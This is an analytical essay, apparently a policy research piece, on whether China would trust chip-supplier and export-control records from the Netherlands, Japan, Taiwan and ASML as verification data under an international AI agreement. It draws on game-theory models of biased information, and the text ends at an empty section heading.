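# Would China trust AI verification data from the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and ASML?

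## Why chip suppliers' data matter and what happened in 2023

Governments that agree to limit advanced AI would need a way to check that each of them complies. Researchers have proposed doing part of this with supplier data, meaning the sales, shipping, servicing and production records of the few firms that make AI chips and chipmaking machines, and the export records of those firms' governments. Most of the firms are in countries that are allies or close partners of the United States. China, the main American rival in AI, would have to decide how far to trust the data.

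ASML is a Dutch company whose lithography machines print circuits onto silicon wafers. Suppose China has declared its advanced chip plants under an AI agreement, but ASML's files show that the company has shipped more machines to Chinese customers than those plants hold, and that spare parts have gone to an address missing from China's list. An undeclared plant would explain this, but so would a reseller's warehouse, a clerical mistake, or an entry that somebody added at Washington's request. Beijing would have to decide how much to trust the files, and whether to let inspectors into the building at that address because of them.

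The method in this example comes from nuclear arms control. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) proposes looking for secret chip plants by monitoring suppliers' sales for undeclared purchases of machines and materials. Satellites and other national technical means (a state's own remote monitoring) would watch for construction, and inspectors would visit suspect sites. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), however, judge in *How to Catch a GPU* that no covert plant could make frontier AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex to hide, and they expect this to hold for some years. That would change if dangerous AI came to need far less computing power, because smaller, simpler plants would then be enough for a violation.

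No AI agreement of this kind exists, so China has never had to accept or reject supplier data about AI chips under one. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight detailed proposals, but assessed only whether the checks would work technically, leaving sovereignty and commerce aside. All the evidence on how China would behave is therefore indirect: theory, the suppliers' own conduct, Chinese statements, and China's record in similar disputes.

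### What there is to count, and who has the records

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party more confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. An inspectorate is an international body that does this for all the parties. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. It carried out about 2,900 field inspections a year in 2019 and 2020. Its inspectors are most effective at sites that a state has declared. To find undeclared sites, the agency has relied partly on voluntary reports from third parties, especially national intelligence agencies. ASML's files would probably reach an AI inspectorate in a similar way, which is one reason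 Beijing might treat them like intelligence reports.

Chips are the easiest part of AI to count. Developers can copy data and algorithms freely, but somebody has to manufacture, ship and power a chip. The UN Scientific Advisory Board, in *Verification of Frontier AI*, adds that computing power is measurable and that one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes roughly 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips through this narrow supply chain than search for secret data centres, partly because developers can increasingly spread one training run over many sites. Using public information, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. However, its catalogue of large data centres gives the location of only 15 per cent.

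Suppliers could fill part of that gap. ASML knows where it delivers its machines. It sold 300 new and 27 used lithography systems in 2025, and servicing and upgrades brought in €8.2 billion, a quarter of its revenue. Its most advanced machines, which no other company sells, use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV) to print the finest patterns. According to an ASML document that TechSpot describes, 314 of these are in use worldwide, none in China, and the company can detect automatically when one loses its connection. The Dutch government has the licence applications. Japan's trade ministry has similar files on firms such as Tokyo Electron, and Japanese companies also supply much of the ultra-pure material that chip plants use. TSMC has the chips' production records and dominates the advanced packaging that AI processors need.

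For a plant in China, the most revealing records would be those on ASML's older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which it has sold there for years and still maintains. Fortune (2024) reported that Washington was urging the Dutch to stop companies from servicing sensitive equipment that Chinese firms already owned. Had the Dutch agreed, they would also have cut off much of the evidence about where that equipment is and how heavily it is used. ASML's records also don't cover machines that it did not build. The trade publication Verdict cites a December 2025 Reuters report that Chinese researchers had built their own prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine.

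### From one licence to three sets of controls

In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to sell an EUV machine, worth about $150 million, to a Chinese customer. Press reports identified the buyer as SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* describes the US effort to stop the sale, based on accounts from people familiar with it. US officials first looked for a way to block the sale themselves. American law let them require a licence for many foreign goods only where US-made parts exceeded 25 per cent of the value, and a government audit found that the machine fell short. They then tried to persuade the Dutch government, holding at least four rounds of talks. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo appealed to Prime Minister Mark Rutte in June 2019, and Rutte received an intelligence report on the consequences of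 a sale when he visited the White House on 18 July.

ASML's export licence for China expired unused on 30 June, and the Dutch government did not renew it. The Dutch foreign ministry said only that licensing was a matter of sovereign discretion. In January 2020, the US ambassador confirmed that Washington had pressed the Dutch to refuse the licence, telling a Dutch newspaper that it had made its view "very clear to the Dutch" (DutchNews, *US ambassador confirms pressure to refuse ASML export licence for China*, 2020). ASML has sold no EUV machine to China since.

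On 7 October 2022 the United States, acting alone, restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and of the equipment for making advanced chips. The equipment rules set the threshold for processors at the 16-nanometre generation, with separate thresholds for memory. Sales of the most advanced tools to Chinese-owned plants now faced a presumption of denial, in practice a ban. But the package's foreign direct product rule, which extends US law to goods that foreign firms make with American technology, covered chips and not the machines that make them, as Swanson (2023) explained in *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing Chip Technology*. Dutch and Japanese firms could therefore have taken over the sales that American firms had lost. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, considered this a serious danger. Its *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese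 Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* estimates that China would have needed decades to replace the American equipment on its own, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help.

American, Dutch and Japanese officials reached a deal in Washington on Friday 27 January 2023, but neither published nor announced it. Early accounts rest on unnamed sources, including the person who confirmed the deal to the Associated Press (Durbin and Madhani 2023, *Biden's huge computer chips campaign against China*). Some officials told CSIS that "understanding" was a better word than deal. Dutch Prime Minister Mark Rutte said his government chose to communicate about it "in a very limited way", and ASML said it did not know the details. Because of this secrecy, a Chinese official reading Dutch records cannot look up what the Netherlands promised Washington, or whether it agreed to share any customer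 data.

The rules that followed are public. Japan announced its plans on 31 March 2023, issued the regulations on 23 May and brought them into force on 23 July. They cover 23 types of equipment. The International Energy Agency's *Export controls on items for the manufacturing of semiconductors* lists eleven for depositing thin films, four for lithography, three each for cleaning and etching, and one each for heat treatment and inspection.

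The Dutch government told parliament on 8 March that it planned to restrict exports, published its order on 30 June and applied it from 1 September. Exporters then needed a licence for the most advanced deposition tools and for immersion DUV machines from the TWINSCAN NXT:2000i upwards, according to ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's export control regulations announcement* (2023). Immersion machines, which print through a film of water, are the most capable DUV machines. A US national commission had recommended in 2021 that all three countries deny China both immersion DUV and EUV machines, to slow Chinese production of 7- and 5-nanometre chips at scale.

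Neither rule names China. The Government of the Netherlands, in *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023), described its order as "country-neutral". According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, Japan's government said that it was not aligning itself with the American measures. The sequence of dates and the details of Japan's procedure make that claim hard to take at face value. Toh and Ogura report in *Japan joins the US and Europe in chipmaking curbs on China* that exports to about 160 destinations, including China, face stricter treatment than exports to 42 territories, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan.

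Still, the allied controls were weaker than the American ones. In CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a former US export control official notes that the deal did not bar Dutch and Japanese citizens from supporting advanced Chinese plants, although US rules bar Americans from doing so. The allies were also slow to act. Chinese imports of chipmaking equipment reached $5 billion in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, with most of the equipment coming from the Netherlands and Japan. Those machines are now in China, and the sellers have the delivery records.

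New US regulations of 17 October 2023 went further than the Dutch rule by restricting some older ASML immersion machines for a limited number of advanced plants. Around the same time, the Dutch government partly revoked a licence it had already granted for two newer models (ASML, *Statement regarding partial revocation export license*, 2024). ASML then had to apply to the US government for licences to export the older NXT:1970i and 1980i. ASML (2024) announced that the Dutch government would take over this licensing from 7 September 2024. The wider dispute over how far US export law should apply in allied countries was still going on in 2026.

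### Taiwan was not a party

Taiwan took no part in the January 2023 deal, though accounts of these events often list it with the Netherlands and Japan. It had already said publicly that it would support enforcement of the US foreign direct product rule, which binds TSMC. The rule covers goods that are the direct product of US technology or software, or that are made with equipment that is itself such a product. American tools are so common in chip plants that a foundry can hardly avoid the rule.

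On 10 June 2025, Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its own register of restricted buyers of strategic high-tech goods, so Taiwanese companies need government approval before they ship such goods to either. The economics ministry confirmed the listing a few days later, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan adds Huawei, SMIC to export control list* (2025). The two firms were among 601 additions, which also included entities in Russia, Pakistan, Iran and Myanmar. Taiwan's trade administration said the update drew mainly on the lists of the UN Security Council and of "friendly countries", according to WorldECR's *Taiwan adds China's Huawei and SMIC to its export control list* (2025).

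### Independent in what sense?

Whether data from such places are independent of the United States is really three questions, and one record can come out differently on each.

Independence of origin depends on who first gathered the information. ASML's service logs meet this test because its own engineers write them. The report that Rutte received in July 2019 does not, because it came from American intelligence, and that would still have been true of its contents if a Dutch minister had repeated them the following week. Taiwan's 2025 list is a less obvious case, but as evidence of what Huawei has done, it adds little to whatever foreign lists Taiwan copied from.

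Independence of control concerns whether Washington can shape or block the data, and the suppliers look weaker here. The United States persuaded the Dutch to withhold one licence, then for a time required its own licences for certain Dutch machines, and it has legal power over nearly everything TSMC makes. None of this shows that an American official has altered a supplier's record, but a suspicious reader in Beijing would start from the fact that Washington has the means to apply pressure.

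Independence of interest concerns whether the sender wants what the United States wants. Dick Schoof, then Dutch prime minister, said in January 2025 that the two countries "are aligned" on China policy (Bloomberg's *Trump to Push Hard on ASML Export Controls, Dutch Premier Says* (2025)). But the March 2023 letter to parliament, quoted in WorldECR's *Dutch confirm additional semiconductor export controls* (2023), listed keeping Dutch technological leadership as one of three aims for the controls. ASML earns money from every machine it is allowed to sell to China. A government and a company in the same country can differ on this test, so their data deserve separate treatment.

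### China as accused and China as checker

How much this matters depends on whether the evidence is being used against China or against another country. In the ASML example, China is the accused. Its government knows whether the plant exists, or can find out by sending someone to the address, so it learns little from supplier data unless a company or province has been hiding something from the central government. It fears a false or exaggerated charge, and has to judge whether the inspectorate and other governments will believe the files and whether responding to them would expose commercial or military secrets.

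An agreement would also bind the United States, and China would check American compliance. Scher and Thiergart likewise frame verification as a problem of how Washington and Beijing could each confirm that the other complies. China would not know beforehand how many AI chips had gone to American customers. It would want to learn this from TSMC's production records, and it would have few ways of its own to count the chips. An ally that wished to protect the United States could leave some shipments out without inventing any data.

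## What a distrustful state should infer from an ally's report

A government can learn even from a source it distrusts. How much it learns depends on how often that source would send the same report if the report were false. Economists and political scientists have modelled this problem since the early 1980s, mostly for advisers and mediators, and their results apply fairly well to a Dutch or Japanese report on a Chinese chip plant. The calculation is simplest when whoever reads the report has no stake in the answer.

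### One report, or the same report twice

Suppose that Brazil puts the chance of an undeclared Chinese chip plant at 10 per cent, and that two sources then report one. Each source would report a plant with probability 0.8 if it existed and 0.1 if it did not. (The numbers are only illustrative.)

A 10 per cent chance means odds of 1 to 9. A report is eight times as likely if the plant exists as if it does not (0.8 divided by 0.1), so it multiplies the odds by eight, making them 8 to 9. That is a chance of 8 in 17, or 47 per cent. If the second source reached its conclusion independently, its report multiplies the odds by eight again, making them 64 to 9, or a chance of 88 per cent.

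The second report is worth much less if the source may have copied the first, because a copy would arrive whether or not the plant existed. Writing *c* for the chance of copying, the odds after both reports are:

1/9 × 8 × [*c* + 0.8(1 − *c*)] / [*c* + 0.1(1 − *c*)]

If *c* is 50 per cent, the fraction on the right is 0.9 divided by 0.55, so the second report multiplies the odds by about 1.6 instead of 8 and raises Brazil's estimate to 59 per cent. If *c* is 90 per cent, the estimate is 49 per cent, hardly more than after a single report.

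Sources can be wrong together even if neither copied the other. If a customer lies to two toolmakers about where it will install their machines, and both rely on its statement, both will repeat the lie. Such sources are correlated, meaning that they share an origin, a method or a motive and so are likely to be wrong at the same time. If the Dutch and Japanese governments had both relied on one American briefing, their two reports would give Brazil little more evidence than one, and Beijing would have good reason to say so.

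### When the sender wants to exaggerate

The analysis so far has assumed that sources make only honest mistakes. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) drops that assumption. In its model, a sender knows a quantity that the receiver does not, and sends a message about it. The receiver then takes an action that affects them both, but they prefer somewhat different actions. Economists call this "cheap talk" because messages are free to send and the receiver cannot check them.

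To apply this result to chip machines, suppose that the number of undeclared machines in China could be anything from 0 to 100, all equally likely, and that an ally always wants the inspectorate to believe there are 10 more than there really are. If the inspectorate accepted exact figures, the ally would add 10 to each. The inspectorate would learn to subtract 10, the ally would add more, and exact figures would soon be uninformative.

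A vaguer message can still be credible. If the ally can say only "fewer than 30" or "more than 30", the inspectorate can assume the middle of the range, 15 or 65. When the true number is exactly 30, the ally wants the inspectorate to believe 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so it has no reason to prefer either message. Below 30 it prefers the first message and above 30 the second, so it tells the truth in both cases. If it wanted to exaggerate by 25 or more, no message would be credible. Crawford and Sobel proved that, under their assumptions, credible messages always give ranges rather than exact numbers, and that communication becomes more informative as the two sides' preferences become more similar.

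That seems discouraging for Beijing, whose preferences differ a good deal from the Dutch government's. But the message "fewer than 30", which goes against the ally's wishes, narrows the number down much more than the message that suits the ally.

### Reports against interest

Calvert (1985), in *The Value of Biased Information*, developed this asymmetry further. He showed that a decision maker who wants only the best outcome, and has imperfect advisers, can rationally prefer biased advice even if neutral advice is just as easy to get. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied the idea to foreign policy, arguing that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can warn a leader of trouble in a way that a neutral adviser's cannot.

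The mechanism is easiest to see in a later version, a game in Letterie and Swank's *Learning and signalling by advisor selection* (1997). A policy maker is considering a project whose value is equally likely to lie anywhere between −10 and +10. An adviser knows the value but can say only "good" or "bad". An unbiased adviser says "good" whenever the value is above zero, so "good" implies an average value of +5 and "bad" implies −5. An enthusiast who would gain an extra 6 from the project, whatever its value, says "good" whenever the value is above −6. His "good" therefore implies an average of only +2, but his "bad" implies −8.

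*Why Only Nixon Could Go to China* (Cowen and Sutter, 1998) argues that on some issues only a right-wing president can credibly signal that a left-wing policy is desirable, because voters would expect a left-wing president to favour it anyway.

A US ally can send four kinds of report about compliance with an AI agreement. For each one, the table starts from a 10 per cent chance of a violation and assumes the ally is quick to accuse China and slow to accuse the United States.

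| The ally's report | Probability of this report if there is a violation | Probability if there is none | Odds of a violation multiplied by | Estimate afterwards | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuses China | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.9 | 17% | Weak |
| Clears China | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 1% | Strong |
| Accuses the US | 0.30 | 0.01 | 30 | 77% | Strong |
| Clears the US | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.7 | 7% | Weak |

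An accusation against China is weak evidence because this ally would accuse China half the time even if China were innocent. A statement clearing China is strong evidence because the ally has passed up a charge it would have liked to make. An accusation against the United States is stronger still, because the ally would almost never damage its protector by mistake. China learns very little when the ally clears the United States, since the ally would have done so in almost any case. The two strong kinds of report are reports against interest, meaning statements that harm the sender or the sender's ally.

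These inferences depend on judging the sender's interests correctly, which is harder when the sender is a company. When ASML denied in 2026 that any of its EUV machines were in China, it cleared China, but it also protected itself from the suspicion that it had let one through. A report that finds no violation is also weak evidence if the sender could not have detected one. And an ally that understood the table could admit a trivial American breach now to look honest later, so a reader should ask how damaging the admission really was.

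### What the sender leaves out

Delivery records carry serial numbers and dates, and somebody can go and look for the machine, so they are not pure cheap talk. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes cheap talk from a second family of models, which began with 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom. In those models, the receiver can verify whatever it is told, so the sender cannot lie but can still withhold information.

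A sender can withhold a file without raising suspicion if the reader doesn't know that the file exists. If the reader does know, they can assume the worst when the sender won't produce it, so any sender with something better to show will produce it. The political scientists Carnegie and Carson point out in *Secrets in Global Governance* that outsiders usually don't know. If France gives a war crimes tribunal intelligence on one Serbian leader, nobody outside can tell whether it has kept back intelligence on others. Carnegie and Carson expect states to use this freedom to protect themselves and their friends and to expose their rivals.

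Genuine records can therefore mislead when an ally chooses which ones to send. Suppose that an ally holds ten separate files on China, each with the error rates from Brazil's example, and sends Brazil one suspicious file if it has one. Even if China has no secret plant, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one of the ten will look suspicious. If there is a plant, the chance is almost 100 per cent. Receiving a suspicious file multiplies the odds of a plant by only about 1.5, so Brazil's estimate should rise from 10 to 15 per cent. A Brazilian official who did not know about the other nine files would raise it to 47 per cent.

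When the United States is the suspect, an ally that withholds damaging records makes its silence weaker evidence of compliance. With the same error rates, if the ally passed on every record that pointed to an American violation, hearing nothing would lower China's estimated probability of a violation from 10 per cent to about 2 per cent. If it passed on only one in five, hearing nothing would lower the estimate only to about 9 per cent. A damaging record that does reach China is equally strong evidence in both cases, provided the ally chose at random which ones to withhold.

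States also hide other countries' violations for reasons unrelated to friendship. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), Carnegie and Carson used declassified documents to study how American leaders handled evidence of other countries' nuclear weapons programmes. They found that leaders shared the evidence, to reassure other governments and organise punishment, unless they thought both that they could not reverse the programme and that news of it would push other states to break the rules too. In 1978, for example, the United States withheld clear signs that Pakistan had misled it about a secret weapons programme. An ally's silence is therefore weaker evidence of China's innocence than an explicit statement that the ally has looked and found nothing.

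### Would a neutral go-between do better?

*Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd 2002) found that the obvious remedy, having a neutral party pass on the information, can fail. In its model, one state is content with things as they are but must decide how much to concede without knowing whether its opponent would go to war to change them. A mediator has some information about the opponent, which is right more often than not, and sends the state a message before it makes an offer. The mediator would be worse off if war broke out, and may also prefer one side's terms.

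The more a state demands of its opponent, the greater the risk of war. A mediator who cares only about peace will therefore say, whatever the evidence, that the opponent is ready to fight, so the state will ignore the warning. It will believe the same warning from a mediator who wants it to get good terms, because that mediator would have told it if the opponent were bluffing. The mediator's sympathy must be moderate, though, because a fanatical supporter would urge large demands even if it knew the opponent was ready to fight.

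Kydd illustrates this with two crises. In 1982 the US secretary of state, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to warn Argentina's ruler, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. The warning was true, but Galtieri did not believe it. In 1999 the Russian government, which was known to sympathise with Serbia, thought NATO was likely to invade Kosovo. Its envoy, Viktor Chernomyrdin, helped to persuade Slobodan Milošević to give in. The two cases offer some support for Kydd's argument, but NATO had already been bombing Serbia for weeks, which may have persuaded Milošević more than Russia's sympathies did.

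An AI inspectorate could face the same problem as the mediator who cares only about peace. If its staff mainly wanted the agreement to survive, they would be tempted to assure Beijing that American declarations were accurate, and Beijing would discount the assurance. Kydd allows two exceptions. A neutral party may be truthful if others can check its statements later and it has a reputation to protect. It may also be believed if both sides are unsure about some fact in the world, rather than one side's hidden intentions. Chips fit the first exception quite well, since inspectors can count them and visit buildings, but they fit the second less well because the accused state usually knows the facts already.

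Kydd also explains why good go-betweens are hard to find. Haig understood the British because he had dealt with them for years, which had also made him partial to them. Similarly, TSMC knows how many chips its American customers have bought because it sells to them, and it can't easily risk upsetting them. Russian officials would be on Beijing's side but would have far less information to give it.

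*The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader choosing between a loyal adviser, who knows less or repeats what the leader has already heard, and a better informed one with a stronger bias. The leader can also listen to both, but that is not always best. As the informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may first drop the loyal one, because that keeps the informed one truthful. If the bias grows further, the leader drops the informed adviser instead. Beijing would therefore have to distrust TSMC severely before ignoring its records became the better choice.

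Thompson (2006), in *Coercion Through IOs*, is more hopeful about neutral bodies, because he means something different by neutrality. He argues that a powerful state that could use force alone takes its case to the UN Security Council first because other governments and their publics can learn something from the council's approval that the state could not credibly tell them itself. The approval is informative because the council's members have conflicting interests and together roughly resemble the world's states. Outsiders learn little from the support of a coalition of like-minded countries.

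Thompson's main evidence is a single case, the Gulf War of 1990–91. The United States obtained twelve Security Council resolutions before using force, and about 40 countries supplied troops, medical staff or equipment. He also cites a January 2003 poll in which two-thirds of Canadians said they would believe the UN over the Bush administration if the two disagreed about Iraq's weapons. Canada is a close US ally, so doubts about American claims extended to friendly countries.

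Kydd's and Thompson's results are compatible. Kydd's mediator is a single actor with one motive, whereas a body that needs the agreement of members with opposed motives includes, for every reader, someone who would have objected to a false finding. If Russian and Pakistani experts on an inspectorate's board signed a finding against China, they would be reporting against their own interests, and Brazil could weigh the finding accordingly. A joint statement by the Netherlands, Japan and the United States would not carry the same weight.

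### When the accused already knows

In these models, the receiver wants to learn the truth, but an accused government usually knows it already. China may reject sound evidence because admitting a violation would be humiliating or invite penalties. Its rejection would therefore be weak evidence about the quality of the data.

The evidence would still matter to third states. Thompson focuses on the governments and publics that will decide whether to help, and excludes the target of coercion from his audience. Carnegie and Carson describe the same need to persuade other governments at the IAEA, where the United States might trust only Britain and Australia with raw intelligence about a suspected weapons programme but need the votes of Ghana and Estonia on the agency's board.

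Which source a government should use depends on whom it needs to convince. Letterie and Swank extend their game to a policy maker who needs parliament's approval for a project. If parliament leans strongly against the project, the policy maker does better with an adviser whose views are closer to parliament's, even though that adviser is less useful to the policy maker personally. Similarly, a government that wanted Indonesia or Brazil to act on a suspected violation might do better with less evidence from a source those countries trusted than with more evidence from Washington.

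An accusation from a distrusted source can make the accused seem less guilty. *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters* (Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce, 2013) shows a similar effect in a model of rational voters, where bad news about a candidate can make supporters more favourable, a reaction often attributed to emotion. In the odds calculation, an accusation lowers the reader's estimate of China's guilt if the reader thinks the ally accuses China more often when China is innocent than when it is guilty, for instance to justify new export controls.

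China might also refuse to let inspectors follow up a report. Other states would judge the refusal by what they expect an innocent state to do. In Kydd's model, even a state that the mediator is biased against will accept mediation if everyone takes refusal as a sign that it has something to hide, but not if everyone takes refusal as a sign of strength. If the evidence looked American, China could more easily defend its refusal by saying that it would not submit to US intelligence, and some third states would accept this as a principled reason. That defence would be weaker if the evidence clearly came from the Netherlands or Japan.

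### What an inspectorate changes

An inspectorate can check only what it receives, and suppliers have reasons to keep their records private. Carnegie and Carson call this a disclosure dilemma, in which a state gains by exposing a rival's violation, but others adapt to the evidence it publishes. Spies lose their sources, and companies lose their advantage when competitors learn their customers, prices or production costs. In a trade dispute with the European Union, South Korea refused to give details of its shipbuilders' costs, citing the harm to its firms. The EU could not tell whether South Korea was protecting trade secrets or hiding a breach.

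Publishing only the conclusions removes the details a sceptic would need to test the claim, and the state making the claim almost always has a stake in the outcome. Carnegie and Carson propose that an international body receive the full evidence in confidence, check it with its own experts and publish a finding. Their paper *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019) compares IAEA practice over time. When the agency became better at protecting intelligence, states shared more of it, and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. The protection need not be perfect. One official told them that member states shared information even though they expected a few governments known for cyber espionage to get into some of his organisation's systems.

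This remedy is awkward for supplier data because ASML will be more willing to hand over its customer files if fewer people see them, but China would want its own experts to be among those people. China would also have its own reasons to limit who sees the files, since many of the secrets in them would belong to ASML's Chinese customers.

An inspectorate that had the records would be most effective against fabrication. It could compare a delivery note with the shipper's papers and the customer's accounts, and visit the site. In Brazil's example, if such checks cut the chance of a false report from 0.1 to 0.02 and changed nothing else, a single report would raise the estimate to 82 per cent instead of 47. Copying is also fairly easy to detect if the inspectorate insists on original records and asks who created each one and when. It would then know whether it had two sources or one, although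 it might still miss that two companies had relied on the same false statement from a customer.

Selective reporting is a harder problem. Carnegie and Carson note that states rarely let an international body collect intelligence or company data itself, so the body depends on what governments choose to send. An agreement could limit that choice by listing in advance the records that every supplier must file, for American customers as well as Chinese ones. Inspectors could then spot gaps. For example, if ASML numbers its machines in sequence and three numbers are missing, inspectors can ask where those machines went.

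An inspectorate can make dishonesty riskier, even though it cannot change what the Dutch government wants, because others will doubt the next file from a state that submits a false one. It also lets an ally show good faith by accepting constraints on itself. Thompson argues that a powerful state reassures others when it accepts the delays, limits and scrutiny of an international body, since a state with worse intentions would avoid them. If Taiwan agreed that TSMC would file complete records on its American customers before anyone knew what those records would show, Beijing would have some reason to believe the records.

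## How the Dutch, Japanese and Taiwanese governments have acted

Nobody has yet asked the Dutch, Japanese or Taiwanese governments to file chip records with an inspectorate, so China would have to judge their reports by their past behaviour. The most useful cases are those in which a government's own interests conflicted with what the United States wanted. Nearly all of them are Dutch, because ASML sells the machines that the United States most wants to keep out of China.

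### Dutch concessions, 2018 to 2024

The Dutch government let ASML's EUV licence expire in 2019, though no law obliged it to. American officials had turned to persuasion after finding that their own rules did not cover the machine. This makes it harder for Beijing to judge how independent the Dutch government is of American control, because persuasion, unlike a regulation, has no published limits for Chinese officials to check. The Dutch foreign ministry said that licensing was a matter of sovereign discretion, but it would have said so whether ministers had agreed with Washington or given in to it.

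If ministers relied on the intelligence report that Rutte received at the White House, they were partly repeating an American judgement.

The Dutch government made a further concession at the end of 2023. ASML had a licence to ship some of the newly restricted immersion machines until the end of that year. Bloomberg reported on 1 January 2024 that US officials had asked the company to stop some of these deliveries early, and by then the Dutch government had partly revoked the licence. Revoking a licence is more awkward than refusing one because the customer has already ordered the machine.

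In September 2024, the Netherlands took over the licensing of two older ASML models from the United States. China's commerce ministry said it was "dissatisfied" and blamed American coercion, according to the South China Morning Post. Although Dutch policy had moved closer to American policy, the change had an advantage for supplier data because the Dutch had regained control of the licensing paperwork.

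American pressure has not always worked. Fortune reported that in April 2024 the US government was about to send a delegation to the Netherlands, including Alan Estevez, the official in charge of US export controls. One of its aims was to stop companies from servicing certain machines in China. Two years later, members of Congress were still trying to do this by law. Schoof told Bloomberg in January 2025 that the Biden administration had "pushed very hard".

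Outsiders can't count the concessions accurately, though, because some are secret. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* describes Dutch and Japanese steps to restrict the supply and servicing of advanced Chinese plants as "often discreet", and says both governments were trying to limit Chinese retaliation. Beijing therefore can't assume that the published rules are all that either government has done for Washington.

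### Nexperia

The Chinese company Wingtech owns Nexperia, a chipmaker based in Nijmegen that produces simple, cheap chips that carmakers use in large numbers. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, used a 1952 emergency law to give himself power to block Nexperia's decisions, though the state did not take ownership. The government said the company was badly run and that its technology might leave Europe. In early October an Amsterdam court suspended Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who founded Wingtech.

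The timing suggested that American pressure was also a reason. A day before Karremans acted, the United States had extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by a blacklisted firm, and Wingtech was on the blacklist. Papers that the Amsterdam court released in October showed that US officials had told Dutch diplomats in June that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace Zhang to qualify for an exemption. Karremans denied acting under American pressure.

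CSIS concludes that US pressure over the ownership rule was part of the reason for the Dutch takeover, which seems fair. The papers show that Washington had told the Dutch what outcome it wanted. But the Dutch might have acted against Zhang without that pressure, since Nexperia's own European managers had gone to court against him.

China responded by stopping exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations. Carmakers ran short of chips, and Honda had to shut down production at plants in Mexico. Karremans suspended his order in November 2025 after talks with Beijing, but the court's measures stayed in force.

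The dispute has since spread to the courts of both countries. In China, Wingtech is demanding 8 billion yuan ($1.12 billion) from Nexperia and others, accusing them of carrying out, or helping to carry out, "discriminatory restrictive measures" by the Dutch side (Zhang, 2026, *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia*). A court in Dongguan has frozen assets worth about 2.14 billion yuan (Global Times, 2026, *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets*). Nexperia is seeking $2 billion from Wingtech and three other defendants for allegedly setting up a rival supply chain in China (Li, 2026, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*).

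On 11 November 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its Chinese claims, with penalties of up to €300 million if it refused. Wingtech replied that the ruling had no legal effect in China and that it would appeal (Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026)). The court-appointed officials overseeing Nexperia now plan to find out whether investors would buy a stake, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026).

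Wingtech is suing people and companies for obeying Dutch orders. If ASML obeyed a Dutch minister's order to give its Chinese customers' files to an inspectorate, those customers might sue it in China on similar grounds. An AI agreement would need to protect suppliers from such lawsuits, and China would have to write that protection into its own law.

The affair also shows that Beijing, like Washington, can put pressure on the Dutch. A Dutch official considering whether to pass on a doubtful accusation against China would have to weigh the risk of another shortage of car parts. This should make false accusations rarer, so a Dutch accusation against China becomes stronger evidence. A Dutch statement clearing China becomes weaker evidence, because the Dutch might have made it out of fear.

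### The MATCH Act

The clearest Dutch resistance to Washington concerns a bill in Congress. The *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, would set allied countries a deadline instead of relying on persuasion. As introduced in the House on 2 April 2026, it would have US officials press every allied country that makes advanced chip equipment to stop all sales to China of immersion DUV machines and certain other tools, except to existing foreign-owned plants. US officials would also press these countries to refuse all licences for supplying or servicing a defined group of Chinese plants, including those of SMIC and Huawei.

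Allies would have 150 days to comply after the bill became law. The United States would then impose its own controls on the exports of any ally that had not complied. US officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the ally was taking concrete steps to comply. The act would expire after five years.

The bill would also close the legal gap that kept the United States from vetoing ASML's EUV sale, by lowering the threshold for American parts from 25 per cent to anything above zero. It would also cover foreign equipment containing chips presumably designed or made with American technology, and nearly all modern machines contain such chips.

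The servicing rules would affect verification most. The bill defines servicing to include remote work such as diagnosing faults and updating software. A consultancy cited in *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* (Faisal, 2026) estimates that Chinese plants have 343 ASML immersion machines. If ASML could no longer service them, an inspectorate would lose much of the evidence that made ASML a useful source.

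Negotiators have since softened this part. ASML would need US permission to service restricted machines in China, but would not face an outright ban, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). ASML's engineers could then keep visiting some plants and writing service logs. To get permission, ASML would presumably have to tell Washington which machines it wanted to service and where they were. The logs would still come from ASML, but the United States would have some insight into them and could prevent them from being written by refusing permission for the visits.

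#### How hard the Dutch have fought

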